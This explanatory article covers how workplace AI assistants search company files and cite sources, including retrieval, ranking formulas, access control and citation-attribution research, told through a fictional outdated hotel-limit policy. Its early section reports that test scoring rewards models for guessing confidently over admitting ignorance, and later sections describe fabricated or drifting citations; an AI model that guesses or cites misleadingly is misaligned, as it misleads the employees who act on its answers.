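# Matching AI answers to an organisation's own documents, and how this affects users' trust

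## What it means to match an AI answer to an organisation's documents

Matching an AI answer to an organisation's documents means finding the passage in those documents that corresponds to each sentence of the answer. Several software companies sell workplace assistants that do this. The assistants run on large language models (LLMs), which are trained on large amounts of text and write answers by predicting the next piece of text. When an employee asks about leave, expenses or a project, the assistant replies with an answer and links to the corresponding files. Readers can use the links to compare the answer with the files, but they may not do so, and a linked sentence can still be wrong.

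A fictional firm has two travel policies on its intranet. The 2024 policy allows 180 euros a night for a hotel. The 2026 policy replaced it and allows 150, but nobody removed the older file. An employee about to book a room in Berlin asks the firm's assistant for the limit.

### Why the model cannot answer from its training

Developers build an LLM by training it to predict the next word across a huge body of text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that this text has no labels marking statements as true or false. The model learns only from examples of fluent language, which makes it harder to learn to tell valid statements from invalid ones. Spelling errors disappear as models grow because spelling follows consistent patterns. A pet's birthday follows no pattern, but a model asked for one still tends to produce a date, because a date usually comes next. The result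 is a hallucination, a fluent statement that is false or has no basis in the material the model received.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the research paper behind that explanation, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. Three attempts gave three different dates, all wrong. The paper also derives a lower bound on such errors. Suppose someone uses a model to sort statements into valid and invalid ones. The model's error rate when it writes is then at least about twice its error rate when it sorts:

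error rate in writing ≳ 2 × error rate in sorting

The approximation holds when wrong answers far outnumber right ones and the model's probabilities fit its training text. When a fact has no pattern behind it, sorting right answers from wrong ones can be little better than chance, which pushes the error rate in writing towards 100%. So if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model that has completed only this first stage of training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

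Later stages of training could in principle teach a model to answer "I don't know", but they often don't, which Kalai and colleagues blame on how tests are scored. Most tests give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a blank, so guessing someone's birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, scores better on average than admitting ignorance. OpenAI compared two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Counting only correct answers would rank the older model, o4-mini, above the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini, by 24% to 22%. But o4-mini abstained on 1% of questions and answered 75% wrongly, while gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% and so answered only 26% wrongly.

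A firm's limit on hotel spending, much like a person's birthday, can't be worked out from general knowledge. The firm could have picked 140 or 165 euros as easily as 150, and the developer who trained the model had no access to the firm's intranet. Without the firm's files, the model can decline to answer or guess a plausible number.

### Store, search, write, cite

The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system searches a document collection and gives the passages it finds to the model, which answers from them. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) named the method. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems* (Weber, 2026) and *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage* (Kim et al., 2026) give similar descriptions of the form common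 today, which has four basic steps.

1. Store. Software extracts the text from the firm's files and cuts it into passages, which engineers usually call chunks. A separate program, the embedding model, turns each passage into a vector: a long list of numbers, built so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The vectors go into a database. All of this happens before anyone asks a question.
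2. Search. The same embedding model turns the employee's question into a vector, and the database returns the handful of passages whose vectors lie closest to it.
3. Write. The system inserts those passages into the prompt, the text that the LLM receives, together with the question. The LLM composes an answer from them.
4. Cite. The assistant shows which passage stands behind which sentence, usually as a small number or link.

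In this basic form, as Weber points out, the LLM plays no part in the search. It works with whatever the database returns, which in the Berlin case might be the clause from 2024, the clause from 2026, or both. Two clauses with almost the same wording have almost the same vectors, so their closeness to the question does little to show which rule is in force. If the search returns the wrong passage, the model will faithfully quote it. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) calls RAG the default for firms with questions about documents the vendor did not train on, but warns that it moves the reliability problem from the model to the search.

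The division of labour is looser in newer systems. *AgenticRAG* (Suresh, Mak and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Microsoft in which the LLM issues its own searches, looks for terms inside a file, opens the full text and searches again, for up to 15 rounds by default, before it returns an answer with citations. Such an assistant could in principle find the 2024 clause, open the file, read the date and look for a later clause that replaces it, but it may not do so every time.

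An AI system can still guess when it retrieves documents. Kalai and colleagues say that retrieval reduces hallucinations, but that the usual scoring still rewards guessing when the search doesn't find an answer. Microsoft also warns, in *What information does Copilot use to answer my prompt?*, that its Copilot assistant may give a more general answer when it finds no relevant source that the user can access.

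### Searching files and training on them

Employees often say an assistant was "trained on our documents" when it only searches them. *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (2026) describes three options. A developer can continue the model's original training on new raw text, or train it on labelled examples such as questions with their answers. Both change the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output. The third option, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), leaves the parameters unchanged and gives the model documents as extra context when a user asks a question.

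This determines what happens when the fictional firm deletes its 2024 policy. A search system stops returning the old clause once its database is updated. A model trained on the 2024 text could keep giving the figure of 180 euros until someone retrained it, and its parameters contain no separate passage that an assistant could link to.

The word "trained" also has different meanings in research and product announcements. *UXer-AI Collaboration Process for Enhancing Trust* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes data that users have "directly trained" into the AI, but the function it describes searches those data, partly using RAG, and compares them with an answer. In *Work smarter with your company knowledge in ChatGPT*, OpenAI announced cited answers from company files and referred to a version of GPT-5 trained to look across multiple sources, which means it was trained in how to search.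 OpenAI also states there that it does not train on customers' data by default, and Microsoft likewise rules out training public models on a company's data.

### Answering from documents, or finding documents for an answer

In the four steps above, the system searches before it writes. A system can also write an answer first and then look for a passage that matches it, which is called post-hoc matching. In the survey *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), 58% of the methods that take evidence from outside the model's parameters retrieve it before writing, and 18% look for it afterwards. Another 20% use evidence supplied with the task, such as a report that a user pastes in for summary.

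Yoon and colleagues' prototype, TW-AI, follows the answer-first order. It serves user-experience designers, who need evidence for their findings when they report to colleagues. A designer gets an answer in one mode, then switches to a verification mode and selects the answer to check. The "Source" function compares it with data the designer has supplied, such as the company's own usability tests, and identifies matching content. Two other functions compare the answer with the web and with the output of other AI tools.

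Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2025), in *On Synthesizing Data for Context Attribution in Question Answering*, define the after-the-fact task. Given a question, a finished answer and a text, the task is to find the set of sentences in the text that fully supports the answer to the question. The definition does not specify where the answer came from, so the task is the same whether the model composed it from the text, drew on its training or made a lucky guess.

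The Berlin question shows why the order matters. Suppose an answer-first system has no policy in its prompt and the LLM produces 170 euros. The matcher finds no clause with that figure, which is a useful warning. If the LLM happens to produce 180 instead, the matcher finds the 2024 policy, and the employee sees a firm figure beside a company document that contributed nothing to it. A retrieve-first system that cites the 2024 policy can produce the same screen, but then the figure probably did come from the file, and the fault lies in the search.

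*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) describes systems that retrieve documents, write an answer from them without citations, and then run a second, independent search for something to cite. The cited source may then differ from the one used to write the answer. It therefore helps to know both whether an assistant's model had the documents when it wrote the answer and when the citations were added. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) treats the timing of citation as a separate design choice.

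### Assistants that cite company files

As of late 2026, the large vendors all offer cited answers from an organisation's own files. Microsoft's Copilot draws on emails, files, chats and meetings for customers with the right licence. It places citations next to the text they support and adds a button that opens the full list of sources. Google's Gemini Enterprise lists its sources at the end of the response, and hovering over a source highlights the part of the answer it supports, according to Google Cloud's *Chat with the assistant*.

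OpenAI launched its version in October 2025 for ChatGPT's business and education plans, and has since turned it into a plugin. Anthropic offers a ready-made search project to organisations on its Team and Enterprise plans. Anthropic's *Use enterprise search* lists vacation policy and expense reports among its sample questions, so the Berlin query is close to the intended use. Anthropic keeps no index for this service. Its assistant, Claude, queries SharePoint, Slack, Gmail or Google Drive live, so the services that hold the files handle the "store" step. Anthropic's *Enterprise Search* describes a related plugin that attaches confidence scores based on a source's authority and its freshness, which is where the two travel policies differ.

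All four vendors limit the search to material the user already has permission to open. This protects confidential files, but it also means two colleagues can get different answers to the same question. If the employee didn't have access to the folder containing the 2026 policy, the assistant could find only the 2024 one.

Vendors' claims about what citations achieve vary. OpenAI's launch announcement promised clear citations in every response, so that users could see where the information came from and "trust the results". The current help page, OpenAI's *Company knowledge in ChatGPT*, is a better guide to using the feature. It tells users to review the source links, where an answer includes them, before relying on the information.

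### Truth, trust and reliance

Suppose the assistant answers that the Berlin limit is 180 euros and links to the 2024 policy. A document in the firm's files does contain this limit, and the employee can confirm that in one click. But an answer about a rule is true only if it gives the rule now in force, and this one does not. Wallat and colleagues note that a wrong answer can carry a correct citation, since the cited document may itself be wrong. Microsoft warns that Copilot can give outdated answers when a user points it at an earlier version of a file, and suggests asking it to confirm the publication date and show the exact section.

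Whether the employee should act on the answer depends not only on the document but also on the possible loss and the effort of checking. Three nights at 180 euros would exceed the current limit by 90 euros in total, and looking at the intranet takes a minute, so the check is worthwhile. Almost everyone would skip checking an answer about where to find the expense form, and they would be right to.

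Researchers distinguish between users' trust in such answers and their reliance on them. Trust is a user's belief that an answer or system is correct. Studies usually measure it with a rating. Yoon and colleagues, for instance, had designers rate the statement "I trust the results made by [the AI feature]". Reliance is what the user does with an answer, whether adopting, changing, checking or rejecting it. Trust and reliance do not always match. An employee in a hurry may book at 180 euros despite doubts about the assistant, while a colleague who trusts it strongly may still open the policy out of habit.

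Reliance is appropriate when the user accepts correct answers and rejects wrong ones. An employee who accepts 150 euros, or who rejects 180 after seeing the date on the policy, relies appropriately. One who books at 180 because the link looked official overrelies. Rejecting a correct 150 is also a failure, though it is harder to notice. If displaying sources led employees to accept more answers, both right and wrong, their trust ratings might well rise, but they would be no better at telling the two policies apart.

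## Finding the right passages in private files

The assistant can base its answer on the current Berlin limit only if the model receives the clause from 2026. To find that clause, software splits the firm's files into passages, scores how well each one matches the question, often by two different methods, and merges the results. It must also leave out anything the employee is not allowed to read.

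### Splitting files into passages

The simplest method cuts a text at fixed intervals, counted in tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. *Three Sides of Retrieval* (2026) describes a company system for HR, procurement and travel documents that uses passages of 512 tokens, a little under a page, with an overlap of 64 tokens between neighbours. These cuts ignore sentence boundaries, so one could fall between "employees may spend up to" and "150 euros a night", and neither half would answer a question about the spending limit. Overlap makes this less likely, but *Benchmarking Google Embeddings 2 against Open-Source Models for Multilingual Dense Retrieval* (2026) points out that an overlap of half a passage doubles the size of the index and may cause a search to return the same text twice.

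Overlapping the passages adds expense and may not improve answers. Bennani (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of Chunking Strategies for Reliable Question Answering*, found no measurable benefit from overlap on a public set of questions. The most cost-effective method was to split at the ends of sentences. Answers got worse once the model received more than about 2,500 tokens of text. The experiment used a small model, Mistral-8B, so this threshold may not hold for larger ones.

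According to *Pursuing Best Industrial Practices for Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Medical Domain* (2026), long passages give the model more context but also more irrelevant text, while short ones are easier to find but may leave out something the model needs. Some systems therefore search short passages, then give the model each match along with the text around it.

A passage taken from a policy may not include the policy's date. If "Travel policy 2024" appears only on the title page, a clause from page six does not show the year. Some systems attach a document's title and headings to every passage, which helps if they include the year.

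### Scoring by keywords

The standard formula for keyword search, BM25, dates from the 1990s. It adds up a score for each word t of the question:

score = Σ IDF(t) × f / (f + k₁ × (1 − b + b × L / L_avg))

IDF(t) = ln((N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

IDF, the inverse document frequency, gives rare words more weight. N is the number of passages in the collection, and n is the number that contain the word. In a collection of 10,000 passages, "hotel" has a weight of 5.28 if it appears in 50 passages, and "limit" has a weight of 1.39 if it appears in 2,000.

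The rest of the formula depends on f, the number of times the word appears in the passage. Each repetition adds less than the one before, at a rate set by k₁. With k₁ at 1.5 and a passage of average length, one mention multiplies the word's weight by 0.40, two by 0.57 and ten by 0.87. The factor never reaches 1, which limits how much a passage can gain from repeating "hotel" a hundred times.

L is the length of the passage and L_avg is the average passage length. Long passages contain more words of every kind, so the formula lowers their scores, and b controls by how much. With b at 0.75, a single mention in a passage of twice the average length counts for 0.28 instead of 0.40. Engineers usually set k₁ between 1.2 and 2 and b between 0.5 and 0.8.

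Keyword search with BM25 works well for exact strings such as a form number or a surname, but fails when the question and the file use different words. *Hybrid Semantic Tool Discovery for Enterprise MCP Gateway* (2026) gives an example from PayPal, where a search engine looks through descriptions of software tools. A request to send a Slack message got no keyword matches because PayPal uses Microsoft Teams, but an embedding search found the Teams tool.

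### Comparing meanings

Embedding search compares the question's vector, q, with each passage's vector, p. The usual measure of their closeness is cosine similarity:

cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (|q| × |p|)

The top line multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds the products. The bottom line divides this sum by the vectors' lengths, so only their direction affects the score. Two vectors that point the same way score 1, and two at right angles score 0. For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the score is 24 / 25, or 0.96. Real vectors contain many more numbers, with 768 in the system from *Three Sides of Retrieval*.

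The evidence is mixed on whether embeddings work better than keyword search, even though they can match "hotel" with "accommodation". *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on 500 questions about a simulated company. Keyword search led to correct answers on 68.8% of questions and embeddings on 51.4%. Keyword search also did better on questions deliberately phrased to share few words with the source, by 44.8% to 32.8%. One possible reason is that embedding models learn mostly from public text, which rarely contains a firm's codenames and acronyms.

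In a test on company slide decks, by contrast, adding embeddings brought the largest single improvement, because a question such as "what drove the decline" rarely repeats the words on the slide (*Conversational Query Engine for Mixed-Modality Heterogeneous Enterprise Data Sources*, 2026). Jeong, Jauhar and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Entities*, found embeddings and keyword search almost level on a smaller version of Sun and colleagues' collection. Embeddings led by 65.1 to 63.7 when GPT-5.5 wrote the answers, but keywords led by 60.8 to 58.8 when GPT-5.6 Luna did. A firm can't tell which will suit its files without trying both, and many systems combine them.

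### Merging and reranking

The two kinds of score don't add up sensibly, since a cosine can't exceed 1 and a BM25 score can be 10 or 20. Reciprocal rank fusion avoids the problem by using only each passage's position in the two lists:

score = Σ 1 / (60 + rank)

Suppose the employee's question and the 2024 policy both say "hotel", while the 2026 policy says "accommodation". The 2024 clause ranks first in the keyword search and second in the embedding search. The 2026 clause ranks third in both.

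| Passage | Keyword rank | Embedding rank | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 policy, 180 euros | 1 | 2 | 1/61 + 1/62 = 0.0325 |
| 2026 policy, 150 euros | 3 | 3 | 1/63 + 1/63 = 0.0317 |

The old policy ranks higher because the formula doesn't use the date. Changing the constant wouldn't help, since the 2024 clause ranks higher in both lists. Cormack, Clarke and Büttcher (2009), in *Reciprocal Rank Fusion outperforms Condorcet and individual Rank Learning Methods*, set the constant to 60 after a pilot experiment and found that the exact value mattered little. Their method beat the best single ranking by about 4% to 5% on average, so merging is usually worthwhile, but it can't correct an error that both lists share.

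Many systems then rerank the leading candidates with a cross-encoder, a model that reads the question and a passage together and scores the passage's relevance. This method is too slow for a whole collection but practical for a few dozen passages. The model may well recognise that a passage about "accommodation" answers a question about hotels. But it scores each passage separately, so it can miss that a later clause has replaced one from 2024 if the older text doesn't say so. A developer can give newer files extra weight, though this risks promoting an unapproved draft from last week.

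An assistant that searches repeatedly has more chances to find the later policy. *WinSyn* (2026) describes the Onyx agent, which can choose between keyword, embedding, combined and exact-text searches in each round.

### Why company files are harder to search than the web

A web search engine can use the links between pages and the clicks of millions of people. An organisation's expenses policy may have no links pointing to it and only a few dozen readers a year, so a search for it has to rely much more on the text.

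Company texts also resemble one another. Sun and colleagues measured how close each document in a sample from the software company Onyx was to its ten nearest neighbours. The average cosine similarity was 0.83, against 0.69 for a collection of web pages. Drafts, copies and yearly editions closely resemble the right document, so a search has little to distinguish them by. More files make the search harder. As Sun and colleagues enlarged their simulated collection from 5,000 documents to about 512,000, both keyword and embedding search found a smaller share of the relevant documents.

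In *VizCopilot*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) list other obstacles in company databases: messy formats, abandoned files, terms that make no sense out of context, and wrong metadata (labels such as a file's date and type). The result can be an answer they call "irrelevantly right", which is plausible but doesn't address what the user wanted to know.

The files are often scattered across systems as well. A project's approval may be in an email, its requirements in a shared document and its latest status in a tracker. An assistant can copy everything into one index, or it can query each system's own search engine in parallel, as the Bloomberg pipeline in Kabra, Kim and colleagues' *EvidenT* (2026) does. Neither approach links notes filed under a codename to the project the employee asked about.

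Scans, charts and tables are also harder to use than plain text. A scanned policy is a picture until software converts it to text, and a hotel limit taken from a table means little without its column heading. *MMEnterprise-Bench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested models on simulated workplace records that included slides, charts and pages stored as images. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, answered 83.3% of questions correctly when the evidence was a single text record, but 52.9% when it was a single image.

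### Who may see which passage

Companies typically grant access by role, so that an HR manager can open salary files and a sales assistant cannot. An assistant has to apply the same rules to every passage. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the example of a claims officer who may read claim 4471, which is in her queue, but not claim 4472. It compares three ways to enforce this:

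- The system stores access rights with each passage, and the database returns only those the officer may read. When the rights change, software has to update every affected passage.
- The firm keeps its most sensitive files in a separate database. This is a strong barrier, but files that several groups need may require several copies.
- The system searches everything and removes forbidden passages before they reach the model. This is the easiest method to build and the weakest, because one faulty filter exposes the text.

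The book's own example combines all three.

Fixed access rules in the database work better than a model's judgement. The survey *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026) reports a test in which database-level checks cut leaks between separate customers' data from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries. The system in *ARBITER* (2025), which asks a language model to apply the access rules, was right 85% of the time, which is far too low for salary files. But fixed rules depend on correct labels. If someone has shared a salary file with the whole firm by mistake, the rules will let it through, and the assistant will make it much easier to find.

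If a permission check fails, the model may paraphrase a confidential file for someone who didn't know the file existed. Information can also leak when every document-level check works. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that a model can infer sensitive facts by combining fragments that look harmless individually. For example, it might reveal a planned merger to an employee by combining a few calendar entries with a travel booking. The review recommends checking permissions again, down to individual names and facts, before the retrieved text reaches the model.

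Even when access rights work properly, an employee can still get the old Berlin limit if only managers can open the 2026 policy. The assistant can't warn the employee about the newer policy without revealing that a restricted file exists.

Who can edit a file also matters, because the search formulas score a passage by how well it fits the question, regardless of who wrote it. If anyone can change a file, someone can mislead the assistant, carelessly or on purpose.

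### Did the search fail, or the writing?

The assistant may wrongly answer 180 euros because the search failed to get the 2026 clause to the model, or because the model received both clauses and chose the wrong one when writing its answer. These errors need different fixes. Researchers tell them apart by giving the model exactly the documents it needs and measuring how much its score rises.

*Benchmarking Deep Search over Heterogeneous Enterprise Data* (Choubey, Peng and colleagues, 2025) presents HERB, a test built around a simulated software company. The company has 530 employees, 30 products and 39,190 items, mostly chat messages, along with documents, meeting transcripts and proposed code changes. The 815 answerable questions usually require several sources. For instance, to name everyone who reviewed a product plan, a system must find the plan, trace the comments on it through chats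 and meetings, and match the names to employee numbers.

The best system with a single round of search, which combined keywords and embeddings, averaged 20.6 out of 100. An agent that could search repeatedly and look up staff and customer records reached 33.0. Both used GPT-4o, an older model. Results for another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, show where the points went:

| What Gemini 2.5 Flash had to work with | Average score |
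|---|---|
| Search across the whole company | 25.4 |
| Search within the right product's files | 41.9 |
| All the right product's files, with no search | 76.6 |
| Only the documents needed for the answer | 85.8 |

Most of the loss came from the search, since the model did well when it was given the right documents. The model's own errors accounted for the remaining 14 points. In a sample of 50 questions on which it scored zero despite having the right documents, 32 answers involved faulty reasoning and 16 overlooked part of the evidence. GPT-4o scored only 61.7 with the right documents, so better search alone would have helped it less.

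Newer models and search methods have closed much of the gap. Before anyone asked a question, Jeong and colleagues built a map of a company's files, with a page for each recurring person, project or product that links to every document mentioning it. They tested the map on 80 questions from EnterpriseRAG-Bench that require more than one document, using a reduced collection of 2,819 files.

| Share of answers correct | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
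|---|---|---|
| Repeated search without the map | 62.1% | 67.1% |
| Repeated search with the map | 73.8% | 80.8% |
| Right documents supplied | 87.1% | 80.4% |

With the map, GPT-5.6 Sol did as well as it did when given the right documents. Better search would therefore have added little for this model and these questions, and the remaining errors came from reading, writing or the automatic grading. Similarly, Suresh and colleagues report that Microsoft's repeated-search system correctly answered 92% of FinanceBench, a set of questions about companies' financial reports. That was within two points of its score when given the true evidence.

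These results are encouraging, but HERB and EnterpriseRAG-Bench use files that language models wrote about invented companies. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated chats stay on topic, unlike real ones. Their full collection of half a million documents is far larger than the one used in the map experiment, and a large firm may well have more.

Retrieving more passages is another way to avoid missing the right one. In MMEnterprise-Bench, the standard search found 41.3% of the necessary records when it returned 10 at a time and 64.8% when it returned 100. With the same increase, GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy rose from 52.6% to 75.9%. The much smaller Qwen3.5-2B did not improve, scoring 23.6% with 10 records and 22.2% with 100. Bennani's advice to keep the context short therefore seems to suit small models better than large ones.

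Extra material can also lead a model to answer when it should decline. MMEnterprise-Bench includes 87 questions that cannot be answered from the records. Gemini 3.8 Flash identified 87.4% of them as unanswerable when it received 10 records, but only 74.7% when it received 50.

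## How a source is attached to a sentence

Once the model has received the 2026 clause, the assistant still has to link it to the right sentence of the answer. The model can write the link itself, or other software can add it before, during or after the model writes the answer. These methods fail in different ways, and their links don't all mean the same thing.

### Agreement and cause

A link from the sentence "The limit is 150 euros a night" to the 2026 policy can mean that the policy agrees with the sentence or that the policy led the model to write it. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) calls the first "corroborative" attribution and the second "contributive" attribution.

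The passage that supports a sentence is often the one that caused the model to write it, but not always. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that misreads a fact in its documents and writes something false. A search for passages that agree with the sentence may find nothing, while a search for its cause finds the passage that the model misread. A passage can also support an answer without causing it, as when a model guesses 180 euros and a matcher then finds the 2024 policy, which gives the same figure.

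Employees who want to know the hotel limit mainly need a source that agrees with the assistant's answer, provided the policy is current. An engineer investigating why the assistant answered 180 needs to know what caused that answer. Most citations in today's assistants are meant only to show that a source agrees with the answer.

### Citations that the model writes

For inline citation, the system numbers the passages in the prompt and instructs the model to put the matching number after each sentence. The model predicts these numbers just as it predicts words, so the answer arrives with its sources attached. The method is cheap and common because it needs no extra software.

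Inline citation can also leave sentences without a source. *GenerationPrograms* (Wan, Hirsch and colleagues, 2025) tested ALCE, a widely used inline prompt, with GPT-4o. When the model cited whole documents, 25% to 40% of its sentences had no citation, depending on the task. A model can also cite the wrong passage or, if it has to write out a web address, invent one. Software can prevent invented addresses by accepting only a document number from the model and looking up the address itself, but this doesn't check whether the model chose the right document.

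Albarede, Moreno and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Generating and Attributing Answers using Logits of Document-Identifier Tokens*, write that inline citations often justify a sentence after the fact instead of reflecting how the model produced it.

### Searching for a source afterwards

The simplest version of post-hoc matching splits the finished answer and the documents into sentences, then links each answer sentence to the document sentence with the nearest vector.

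Software that matches sentences by similarity can always find a nearest sentence in the source, even when nothing there is relevant. Batista, Vatai and Wahib (2025), in *Think Before You Attribute*, asked three chatbots to summarise a scientific paper and matched the summaries back to it. ChatGPT had invented part of its summary, and the software linked the invented sentences to seemingly random parts of the paper. A minimum similarity score would remove some of these links, but it probably wouldn't remove a link from a sentence that says "180 euros" to an almost identical clause that says "150 euros".

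Even with few candidates, the nearest sentence is often the wrong one. Batista and colleagues tested the method on a public dataset they had cleaned by hand, with at most 12 quotations per question. The nearest quotation was the right one for 71% of sentences. The figure rose to 75% when a classifier first predicted whether a sentence needed no source, one source or several.

A language model can instead judge which sentences support the answer. This comes closer to testing entailment, which means that a reader who accepts the passage must also accept the sentence in the answer. Radevski and colleagues compared the two approaches on SQuAD, where the evidence for an answer is usually in one place, and HotpotQA, where it is spread over several sentences. The scores below combine the share of chosen sentences that did support the answer with the share of all supporting sentences that the method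 found.

| Method | SQuAD | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of embeddings (E5) | 50.9 | 19.1 |
| Large language model, prompted (Llama 70B) | 95.5 | 52.5 |
| Small language model, trained for the task (Llama 1B) | 96.1 | 78.2 |

The small model did best because of how Radevski and colleagues trained it. They picked sentences from Wikipedia and had a large model write a question and answer from them, so they knew the correct source of each answer in advance. They used about a million of these examples to train the small model to find sources. A firm could run a model this size cheaply on every answer, though company files are messier than Wikipedia.

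### Choosing quotations before writing

A system can also choose its sources before it writes. In a method called Attribute First, the model marks the relevant parts of the documents, then writes each sentence from the parts assigned to it. The system links each sentence to its sources using a record of which parts the model received for it.

Wan and colleagues' GenerationPrograms turns the plan into a short computer program. One line might have the model merge sentence 2 with sentence 101, and another might have it paraphrase sentence 14. Software runs the program, and every source sentence it uses becomes a citation. On a set of questions that need long answers, every sentence had a citation, and citation quality scored 94.4, compared with 55.4 for the inline prompt. The answers were less similar to the reference answers, scoring 32.3 compared with 39.4, though human raters saw a smaller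 loss.

The record shows which sentences the model was told to use, but it doesn't guarantee that the model reworded them correctly. GenerationPrograms can also start from a finished answer and write a program that would reproduce it. Wan and colleagues call this contributive too, but a program written afterwards shows only how the answer could have been produced.

Short quotations can lose their context. A quotation that reads "150 euros a night" supports the figure but omits the country, the year and that the price is for hotels. *LAQuer* (Hirsch, Slobodkin and colleagues, 2025) measured this on news summaries written with Attribute First. The quotations supported 80% of individual facts as worded in the summary, but only 58% once the facts were rewritten to make sense on their own, with names in place of "he" or "they".

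LAQuer lets the reader choose what to check. Someone highlights a few words of an answer, such as "150 euros", and a language model rewrites them as a complete statement: "The limit for a hotel in Berlin is 150 euros a night." The system then looks for the shortest passages in the documents that support it. On long answers written without citations, this reduced the text to read from about 4,600 words to 38, not counting common words such as "the". The passages supported the complete statement in 65% of cases according to an automatic check, and in 60% of a small sample that Hirsch and colleagues judged. For summaries, they found support in only 39%. GPT-4o produced the highlights from the facts in each answer, so real readers may choose differently.

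### Reading the model's internal states

As a model processes text, it represents every word as a vector that reflects the word's context. Software can compare the vectors for the answer with those for the documents and link the words whose vectors are most similar. This method needs access to the model's internals, which vendors of closed models don't usually provide.

Hirsch and colleagues tried this method as the matching step in LAQuer. It found adequate support for 18% of statements in the long answers, while prompting a language model to find support succeeded for 65%. Restricting the method's search to quotations chosen in advance raised its success rate to 38%. The method seems to struggle with whole documents, although earlier research had found it more accurate than prompting GPT-4 on single paragraphs.

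Albarede and colleagues use a different internal signal. Their system, LoDIT, puts a short label such as AA or BB before and after each document. Each time the model chooses its next word, it scores every word or fragment it could write, including the labels. If BB scores relatively high when the model writes "150", this suggests that document BB contributed. LoDIT combines the highest scores across a sentence and cites the documents that rank highest.

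Models favour some labels and positions whatever the documents contain, so Albarede and colleagues first retrain the model to reduce this bias. LoDIT then beat earlier systems on several measures in a public test and added little delay. The scores don't show what the model would have written without the document, although Albarede and colleagues regard them as evidence that the document caused the answer.

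### Removing passages and rerunning the model

A more direct way to test whether a passage caused a sentence is to remove the passage from the prompt and measure how likely the model still is to write that sentence. Software can read this probability from the model without generating a new answer.

Suppose the prompt contains both travel policies and the model answers 180 euros. With both clauses present, the probability of that answer is 60%. It falls to 2% without the 2024 clause and rises to 95% without the 2026 clause. ContextCite converts such probabilities into log-odds, which have no upper or lower limit and are therefore easier to fit with a simple formula:

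logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

The three values are 0.41, −3.89 and 2.94. Removing the 2024 clause lowers the log-odds by 4.30, so the answer came largely from that clause. Removing the 2026 clause raises them by 2.54, so the current rule had made 180 less likely, but not enough to prevent that answer.

Testing every sentence in this way takes one run per sentence. ContextCite usually needs fewer:

1. It removes a random selection of sentences, about half of them on average, and records the log-odds of the original answer. It repeats this with new selections.
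2. It fits a formula that predicts the log-odds from the sentences that remained: logit(p) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d. Here v is 1 for a sentence that stayed in and 0 for one that was removed.
3. It uses each sentence's weight, w, as its attribution score.

A few runs are enough because most answers depend on only a handful of sentences. The fitting method, LASSO, relies on this and pushes the weights of unimportant sentences to zero. For one question about the weather in Antarctica, Cohen-Wang and colleagues used 32 runs on a text of 98 sentences and traced the answer mainly to two of the sentences.

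Duplicate passages, which are common in company folders, make this approach less reliable. If the prompt contains the 2024 clause twice, removing one copy changes little, so a test that removes one sentence at a time may give both copies a score near zero. ContextCite handles duplicates better because some of its random selections leave out both copies. But its formula adds up the effects of individual sentences, which is only roughly accurate for duplicates.

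Thirty-two extra runs for each answer also take a lot of computation. *AttriBoT* (2024) reduces the computation needed for removal tests with shortcuts, such as using a smaller model to rule out most of the text first, but loses some accuracy. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) trains an estimator to predict the scores from the model's attention weights, which govern how much each word draws on earlier ones. The estimator is trained once and then used on new answers.

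Knowing which passage caused an answer can help to catch errors, even if that passage is outdated, as the 2024 clause is. Cohen-Wang and colleagues reasoned that a statement is less likely to be accurate if the passages that led to it don't support it. They found that giving a model the passages that led to its statements made it much better at checking them.

### Bloomberg's EvidenT

Kabra and colleagues set out to fix citations in a working company assistant. Bloomberg first ran a month-long pilot in which 55 employees, in roles such as support, operations and compliance, asked about 4,000 questions. The assistant used ordinary inline citation and had three recurring problems:

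- Some links were invented. They looked plausible but did not match any document the search had returned.
- Some links led to a real document that did not contain the text in question, which Kabra and colleagues call citation drift.
- Some links led to the right document, but readers had trouble finding the relevant lines in a long file.

EvidenT, the system they built in response, adds a check between searching and writing. After the search, a language model copies out relevant passages word for word, each with the address of its document. Software then compares every passage with the document at that address:

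overlap = five-word sequences of the passage that also occur in the document / all five-word sequences of the passage

If the overlap is above 0.7, the software keeps the passage. If it is between 0 and 0.7, the software cuts the passage down to the part that matches. If it is 0, the software looks for another retrieved document with an overlap above 0.7. If it finds one, it corrects the address, and otherwise it drops the passage.

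In a second call, the language model writes the answer from the remaining passages and puts a citation after each sentence. Clicking on a citation opens the document at the highlighted text. This deals with the third problem from the pilot.

Kabra and colleagues chose word matching over a model that tests entailment because such models are slower and are trained mostly on general text, which differs from Bloomberg's technical files. EvidenT takes about 12 seconds per question, compared with 10 for the ordinary assistant. The check is often needed, because the larger of two test models gave the wrong address for 13.5% of the passages it copied, and the smaller one did so for 24%.

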